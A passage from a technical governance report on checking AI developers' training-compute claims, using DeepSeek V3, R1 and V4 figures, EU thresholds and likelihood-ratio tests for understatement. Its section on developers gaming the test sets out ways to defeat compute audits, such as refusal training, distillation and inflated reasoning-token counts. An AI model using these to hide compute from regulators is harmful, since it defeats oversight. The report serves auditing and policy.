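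Erdil concluded that DeepSeek's figures for V3 were what one would expect and that there was no evidence of underreporting. He attributed V3's lead over Llama 3 70B to better algorithms, since Meta's model lacked several of V3's architectural features, and suspected that DeepSeek also had better data. A compute estimate based on benchmark scores counts the gains from both as extra compute. V3's post-training also included reasoning distilled from an early R1 model, which may account for part of its GPQA score.

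### The estimate for R1 and the disclosure

R1 was harder to check because the paper DeepSeek released with it in January 2025 included no compute figures. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left them out deliberately, and that they would have revealed more chips than the company wanted to admit to.

Erdil estimated the RL compute of R1-Zero from the training method. The cost is the number of updates, times the questions per update, times the attempts per question, times the tokens per attempt, times the active parameters, times the operations per parameter. He counted eight operations per parameter for every token, four for generating it, because V3's attention is unusually heavy on arithmetic, and four for the backward pass:

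8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Erdil put the result at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just under a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. At the same 23% utilisation, this would have taken about 490,000 H800-hours and cost $1 million. He read the number of updates and the average length from charts in the paper. The paper didn't include the number of questions per update or attempts per question, so he took these from an earlier DeepSeek project and called them the largest source of uncertainty. A second RL phase might have doubled the cost and a smaller batch might have halved it, so he kept $1 million as his estimate for everything DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1.

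In September 2025, *Nature* published the R1 paper with a supplement that contained the missing figures. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives the breakdown:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek's chip count is consistent with its GPU-hour totals. It gives the count as "64*8", or 512 H800s, which ran for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 on R1. That comes to 101,376 and 40,960 GPU-hours, as in the table. Some reports gave 648 chips, probably because the asterisk had dropped out. With 648 chips, R1-Zero alone would have taken about 128,000 GPU-hours.

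The $294,000 is the cost of turning V3-Base into R1. V3-Base had cost $5.57 million by DeepSeek's accounting, for a total of about $5.9 million. The table also omits the experiments that DeepSeek first ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

Erdil's estimate was therefore 3.4 times too high for the whole of R1 and nearly five times too high for R1-Zero. The gap in FLOP is much larger:

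| R1-Zero's RL phase | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per update | 1,024 | 32 |
| Attempts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total attempts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| H800-hours | about 490,000 | 101,000 |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6.1 × 10²³ | about 6 × 10²¹, calculated |
| Utilisation | 23%, assumed | about 1%, calculated |

The batch size is the assumption most likely to explain the gap. Erdil had expected his figure to be off by a factor of perhaps two, but it was 128 times too high. There were slightly more updates than he assumed, so he overestimated the total number of attempts by about 100 times. But the chips also did only about a twentieth as much useful arithmetic per hour as in pretraining, which partly offset this error and left his estimate of hours about five times too high. Erdil had considered low utilisation but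 dismissed 5% as unrealistic.

Waiting for long answers may explain the 1% utilisation. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts per round and then split them into 16 updates, so the 10,400 updates took 650 rounds, or about 18 minutes each over 198 hours. DeepSeek's public service produced about 50 tokens a second for each request. At that speed, an attempt that reached the 32,768-token limit used for most of the run would take 11 minutes, and one that reached the later limit of 65,536 would take 22. A few very long attempts could have left most of the cluster idle for much of each round. The average of 4,000 tokens may also be too low, in which case the true utilisation was somewhat higher.

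DeepSeek's wording could also mean that each of the 10,400 steps used all 8,192 attempts. R1-Zero would then have used about 10²³ FLOP at 18% utilisation, which looks more normal. But each round would have lasted only 68 seconds, enough to generate about 3,400 tokens at the speed of the public service, and the average attempt was longer than that. The paper also defines a step as a single update, so each step almost certainly used 512 attempts.

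The only source for these hours, as for V3's, is DeepSeek itself. The nearest comparison is MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from another Chinese company with 46 billion active parameters. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks in its RL stage, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, and put the cost at $530,000. R1's total is a little over half of those hours, for a model with somewhat fewer active parameters. If the R1 figures are true, Patel and colleagues misread DeepSeek's silence, because R1 needed only a quarter of the chips that DeepSeek had already said it used for V3.

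The weights helped much less in estimating R1's RL than they had with V3. They show the number of active parameters for both models, but not how many attempts DeepSeek generated or how long its chips stood idle. An expert with the weights and a detailed paper misestimated the FLOP by a factor of about 100. This hardly affected the total for R1 because RL was such a small part of it, but an error that large would dominate the estimate for a model with as much RL as pretraining.

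### Final runs and research spending

Denain and Wu's work gives an idea of how much spending the $5.6 million leaves out. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research and development spending on compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs and compared it with that spending. They matched the spending to the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for most of a model's research before the release. They converted FLOP into dollars with

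cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

In the public test, the pretraining estimate uses 15 to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, which gives a cost of between $2.6 million and $12 million for V3. DeepSeek's pretraining figure of $5.3 million is well inside that range. For RL, the appendix uses 1 to 10% utilisation, a range that just reaches the figure calculated for R1-Zero.

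| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

These estimates are very uncertain. Hailuo 02, a video model, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimate, and Denain and Wu put that model's cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. This understates the share, because the research spending still includes work on video. Z.ai's figure leaves out the cost of hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

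If DeepSeek's share were between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 would imply research compute of $26 million to $61 million. This estimate is rough because it covers only two models and relies on other companies' ratios, but even the low end is at least four times the figure in the headlines.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is larger still, but it covers DeepSeek's whole fleet. It includes $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for running them, or about $640 million a year over an assumed life of four years. Training V3 and R1 would make up less than 1% of that, far below the share at any of the three companies. DeepSeek also used its chips to serve customers and train other models, and High-Flyer used some for trading. Some of the chips may have arrived after V3 was trained, or the estimate may be too high.

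The same figures do support DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Dividing $2.54 billion among 50,000 chips running continuously for four years gives about $1.45 per chip-hour. If the chips were idle a quarter of the time, the cost would be about $1.90 per hour of use.

Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip some research by learning what has worked for others, through publications, rumours or a competitor's outputs, so it would be expected to spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the idea is right, other companies paid for part of the research behind V3, and even a full audit of DeepSeek's spending would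 not include that part.

### What DeepSeek disclosed for V4

DeepSeek released previews of two new models in April 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough information to repeat the calculation. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, and V4-Flash, which has 13 billion, on 32 trillion. The counting rule gives:

- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
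- V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute is therefore 3% below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Another trillion training tokens would have brought it to the threshold. The estimate also leaves out the part of attention's compute that grows with the length of the training passages, and V4 handles passages of up to a million tokens. Post-training needs to add only 3 × 10²³ FLOP to cross the threshold. That is about half of what Erdil had estimated for R1-Zero and about 50 times what DeepSeek's disclosure implies for that model.

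It is unclear how much compute V4's post-training used. DeepSeek first used fine-tuning and RL to train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or work with tools, and then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports more than ten specialists and notes that the V4 report does not confirm the common suspicion that DeepSeek distils from GPT or Claude. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a parent model in distillation. If the specialists count as parents, most of the RL behind V4's abilities would be left out of its legal compute total.

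Converting V4-Pro's compute into hours requires knowing which chips DeepSeek used. At V3's rate of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H800-hour, its pretraining would have taken about 8 million hours and cost about $16 million at $2 an hour. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says DeepSeek probably still relied on Nvidia chips. Techzine's *DeepSeek is back with V4, slashing agentic AI costs* reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek says it tested one of its techniques for speeding up mixture-of-experts models on both, but that doesn't show which chips it used for the training run. Huawei chips have a different peak speed, so outsiders who don't know the mix can't calculate utilisation as Erdil did for V3.

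Any cost figure for V4's final training run would leave out some of the model's total cost. ChinaTalk cites the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, which reported that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025 and delays from moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips.

DeepSeek's newer models also show how quickly benchmark scores can stop tracking pretraining compute, even within one company. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2, a later model built on V3's design, on most benchmarks. By the counting rule, V4-Flash's pretraining took about a quarter less compute than V3's. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, the base version of that model performs as well as V4-Pro's with far fewer active parameters, and DeepSeek credits better pretraining data for part of the gain. These scores are for base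 models, so RL and long reasoning can't explain them. An estimate from scores would give V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro the same pretraining compute, although V4.1-Flash would have needed many more tokens than V4-Pro to use that much.

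## Combining the observables to test a claim

Erdil could check DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek had released the weights and published a token count. With a closed model, a tester has only benchmark scores, answers to obscure questions, reported reasoning tokens and prices. Each gives a rough estimate of training compute. A standard statistical calculation shows how strong such estimates are as evidence against a developer's claim.

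A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have a reason to declare only 3 × 10²⁴, because the real figure is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the declared one is below it.

### How much one reading counts

Treat each observable as a noisy reading of the base-10 logarithm of compute, with errors that follow a bell curve of standard deviation σ. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a particular reading if the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, divided by the probability of getting it if the developer used 3 × 10²⁴. For a reading z, a declared value a and a true value b, all as logarithms, the bell curve gives

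likelihood ratio = exp([(z − a)² − (z − b)²] / 2σ²).

A typical reading lands on the truth, so z = b and the second square disappears. The first becomes d², where d is the distance between the two figures in powers of ten:

typical likelihood ratio = exp(d² / 2σ²).

Here d = 1, because the developer understated its compute tenfold. If the 90% band extends a factor of 10 in either direction, σ is the base-10 logarithm of that factor divided by 1.645, or 0.61, since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. The reading is then exp(1 / (2 × 0.61²)), or about four, times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true.

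| 90% band | Where a band of this size comes from | Typical likelihood ratio | Chance that the reading favours the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | Li's estimate of total parameters | 200 to 1 | 5% |
| 5 times | Epoch AI's score-based estimates for ordinary models | 16 to 1 | 12% |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's "Likely" label | 4 to 1 | 21% |
| 13 times | Li's test, with a further band of 10 for sparsity and token count | 3 to 1 | 23% |
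| 31 times | Epoch AI's "Speculative" label | under 2 to 1 | 29% |

These ratios are illustrations. They assume bell-shaped errors, but real errors have more outliers. They also compare the declared figure with a single alternative, although a tester would not know in advance how large a lie to test for.

Li's test would give a ratio of 200 to 1 if the developer had misstated its parameter count tenfold. To get from parameters to compute, the tester must also guess how many parameters are active and how many tokens the developer trained on. If that guess has a 90% band of 10 times, adding its variance to that of the test widens the total band to about 13 times, and the ratio drops to 3 to 1. A tester who knows that the model is a mixture of experts can guess better, which narrows the total band to about 6 times and gives a ratio of 9 to 1.

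The probability that the developer lied depends on how common such lies are as well as on the likelihood ratio. If a regulator thinks that one declaration in twenty is understated tenfold, the prior odds of a lie are 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability of a lie from 5% to 17%, which would justify little more than a request for documents. A ratio of 200 raises it to 91%.

Because d is squared, the ratio rises steeply with the size of the understatement. With a band of 10 times, a hundredfold understatement gives a ratio of about 220 to 1, while a threefold one gives 1.4 to 1. This kind of test therefore gives almost no evidence against a developer that is slightly over the EU threshold and reports a figure slightly under it.

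The formula also assumes that the readings scatter around the truth, which isn't the case for a reasoning model's uncorrected benchmark score. If reinforcement learning and long answers raised an honest developer's scores as much as ten times more pretraining would have, a tester using a band of 5 times would find 16 to 1 evidence against a true statement. The tester has to subtract the uplift first, then widen the band because the uplift's size is uncertain. A band of 10 times for the corrected score is probably generous, given how much the uplift varied among the open-weight pairs.

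### What several readings add

If several readings have independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply. A corrected score with a band of 10 times, a recall test with a band of 13 and an estimate from prices with a band of 31 have ratios of 3.9, 2.9 and 1.8, which combine to about 21 to 1. The regulator who started at odds of 1 to 19 would then think a lie slightly more likely than not.

Errors that have a common cause add much less. For n readings with the same σ, where ρ is the correlation between any two errors,

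typical likelihood ratio = exp(n × d² / (2σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])).

With bands of a factor of 10, two independent readings give a ratio of 15 to 1, and ten give about 750,000 to 1. If the readings' errors have a correlation of 0.5, two give only 6 to 1 and ten give 12 to 1, and adding more readings could not raise the ratio above 15 to 1.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between scores on benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 between scores on benchmarks of different categories. Some correlation is to be expected if larger training runs improve all scores. The tester needs the correlation between the errors that remain after accounting for compute, which is harder to measure.

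There is a good reason to expect that correlation to be high. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, described the abilities of a model from family f as

ability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f,

where θ_f and ν_f measure how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. Within a family, the fit to log compute was very good, with more than 90% of the variation explained. Between families, the two constants differ, and a tester who doesn't know them for a new model will make the same mistake on every benchmark. Averaging over forty benchmarks removes the quirks of each one but leaves this error in place. That may be why Epoch AI's procedure overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute more than fourfold even though it took a median over many benchmarks.

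### Whether knowledge and reasoning separate

A second measurement would help more if it tested an ability that pretraining and reinforcement learning affect differently. Recall of obscure facts seems to be such an ability, and several groups have searched large tables of benchmark scores for signs of it.

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning, because it emphasises mathematics and code, and the third as programming, with no separate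 combination for knowledge.

Later analyses also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second that was barely larger than components found in random data of the same shape. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks and weak at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which suggests that it reflects one company's priorities more than a split between knowing and reasoning.

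*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) did find a separate knowledge dimension. It modelled twelve benchmarks as mixtures of a few hidden skills. Each skill depends on the logarithm of the parameter count, the logarithm of the number of training tokens and the product of the two, plus a constant for each family. In the version with three skills, the paper named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on model size and only a little on tokens. Knowledge depended strongly on both and seemed to depend less on the family, which is desirable in a measure of compute.

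The skill names need some care, because Maia Polo and colleagues chose them by their own reading of the results. The "knowledge" skill came from benchmarks of common sense and school science, with tasks such as completing a description of an everyday scene, which has little in common with recalling the year a museum was founded. MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, counted towards reasoning. The models they studied also predate reasoning models.

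Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, explain why the labels are partly a matter of choice. One can mix the hidden skills into new combinations and adjust the benchmark weights to match, and the model will predict exactly the same scores. The data therefore can't show which combination is "knowledge". Cai and colleagues give each skill a fixed meaning by naming anchor benchmarks, each assumed to measure only that skill. Their skills include mathematical reasoning and instruction following. A set of obscure facts would be a natural anchor for knowledge, but the leaderboards used in these studies don't include one.

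*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a partial split. The researchers analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. In their preferred statistical model, the chance of a correct answer depends on a general ability and a separate ability specific to the benchmark. They then measured how each ability changes with parameter count, controlling for who submitted the model and how it was post-trained.

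| Ability | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters | Reliability of the gain (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Specific to MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Specific to GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Specific to BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Larger models do better on GPQA, but almost entirely because their general ability is higher. On MMLU-Pro, size brings a further gain, which Hardy and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's reliance on knowledge. Maia Polo and colleagues, however, counted MMLU-Pro as a reasoning benchmark. The extra gain is much less stable than the general one, and the table measures size in parameters, not compute. Many of the leaderboard's models are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, so the 4,000 entries contain far fewer independent cases.

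*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, 2025) reached a similar result by splitting answers into a retrieval phase and a reasoning phase. Models with more parameters were better at both, but the gain was larger for knowledge. Reasoning helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but could hurt in subjects that rely on knowledge. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats knowledge and reasoning as ends of a continuum, because most tasks need some of each.

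Ordinary benchmarks therefore give a tester roughly one measurement and weak evidence about a second. A purpose-built recall test separates recall from reasoning far better, since R1's reasoning training barely changed its score on Li's test. In the example, if a developer used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and did a lot of reinforcement learning, its model should have high reasoning scores and modest recall. If it used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its model should usually score high on both.

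Even these two readings probably share an error. Li's test tracks parameter count, and the reasoning skill in *Sloth* also depends mainly on model size. If a developer trained a small model on an unusually large amount of text, both readings would underestimate the pretraining compute.

### A developer who games the test

Random errors are easier to handle than deliberate ones, because a developer that wants to hide a tenfold understatement can push several readings in the same direction at once.

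Training the model to refuse questions is the simplest method. Suppose the developer trains it to decline obscure questions until the recall-based estimate falls tenfold, a smaller drop than refusals probably caused for Claude Sonnet 4. The estimate then matches the declared figure, and the ratio from recall changes from 3 to 1 against the claim to 3 to 1 in favour of it. The combined evidence against the claim drops from 21 to 1 to about 2 to 1. A careful tester would discard a recall score that comes with many refusals, leaving 7 to 1 against the claim from the other two readings.

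A developer can attribute high scores to distillation by saying that it trained on a stronger model's outputs. The tester must then widen the band on the score, and with a band of 31 times, the score provides evidence of less than 2 to 1. Recall is still useful because distillation has little effect on it. But if the developer also trains the model to refuse questions, the three readings together provide about 1 to 1, which is no evidence.

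Distillation can also make the declaration true. A developer could train a large model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, use it to teach a smaller one pretrained with 3 × 10²⁴, and release only the smaller one. The European Commission's guidelines leave the parent model's training out of the total, so the developer's declaration would be correct. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical way to check whether a developer avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or training across several sites. The American order has since been revoked, and Britain's arrangements are voluntary.

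A developer that understates its pretraining compute can also overstate the number of hidden reasoning tokens, because long reasoning would explain a high score from a small training run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that ten times more compute at answer time is equivalent to about 5 times more pretraining compute. If the developer reports ten times the real token count, a tester who corrects for answer length will lower the estimate of pretraining compute by that factor of 5. The corrected score then favours the false claim by about 1.7 to 1.

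Inflating the token count is easier to catch than understating it, because auditing methods such as CoIn look for invented tokens. The answers would also arrive too quickly for their claimed length.

Disagreement between readings is useful. If two honest, independent readings are each within a factor of 10 of the true value in 90% of cases, they should be within a factor of about 26 of each other in 90% of cases. If a score implies 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a recall test implies 3 × 10²³, the 100-fold gap suggests refusals or distillation. An honest company that distils its models would produce the same gap, so the gap is a reason to ask how the developer trained the model but weak grounds for an accusation.

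### Disclosures that would narrow the bands

A few facts about a model would help a tester more than extra benchmarks would. The bands below are again illustrative, based on errors measured on other models.

| Disclosure | Main uncertainty left | 90% band | Typical ratio for a tenfold lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, corrected score only | Size of the uplift | 10 times | 4 to 1 |
| RL token count | Training data, algorithms and RL recipe | about 5 times | about 15 to 1 |
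| Base checkpoint | Training data and algorithms | about 5 times | about 16 to 1 |
| Active parameters | Number of training tokens | about 2.4 times | thousands to 1 |

The active parameter count is the most useful observable, because it leaves only the token count to guess. Recent open models with published token counts were trained on about 5.5 trillion (Olmo 3) to 33 trillion tokens (DeepSeek V4-Pro). A model with 37 billion active parameters would need 135 trillion tokens to reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the highest of these. The ratio in the thousands relies too heavily on a bell curve based on a handful of token counts, but even without it, 135 trillion tokens is an implausible amount of text. For a closed model, an auditor would have to check the active count in the configuration file, which reveals much less than the weights.

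A base checkpoint has had no refusal training, reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, so testing it avoids most of the tricks above. The tester could compare it with other base models whose training compute is known. Ruan and colleagues' set of 77 base models shows that this is feasible, although the set would need newer models. Better data, or a stronger model's text in the pretraining corpus, could still affect the checkpoint's scores. A dishonest developer could also hand over the wrong checkpoint, but Li's method of counting the mistakes two models share might reveal that it wasn't the base of the released model.

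The RL token count narrows the correction to the score and also gives the RL compute, at about eight operations per active parameter for each token. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, 10 trillion RL tokens would add 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and double the declared total. Erdil overestimated R1-Zero's RL compute about a hundredfold because the token count was missing. The count is the hardest disclosure to verify, since an auditor would need the training logs or at least the chip-hours.

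Compute figures for smaller models in the same family would help too. Maia Polo and colleagues' method can estimate a family's efficiency from a single member, which removes much of the error that all benchmarks share. This works only if the developer stated the smaller model's compute honestly, since understating compute by the same factor across the family would leave the comparison looking normal.

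### What policy writers conclude

Ord suggests that compute thresholds might survive in two tiers, one for any model pretrained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models with post-training that lets them benefit from heavy computation at answer time. By his rule of thumb, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more compute per answer could perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷. He doubts his own proposal because it makes the rules more complex and less clear-cut, and he thinks a threshold that counted answer-time compute directly would regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker goes further and argues that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Ansari also reports four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos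 identified for a developer to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using far more compute at answer time than would normally be efficient. The last requires no additional training compute, and none of the threshold rules that Ansari reviews covers it. Ansari still wants to keep training compute as a first screen for models that may be highly capable, with other rules for models in use.
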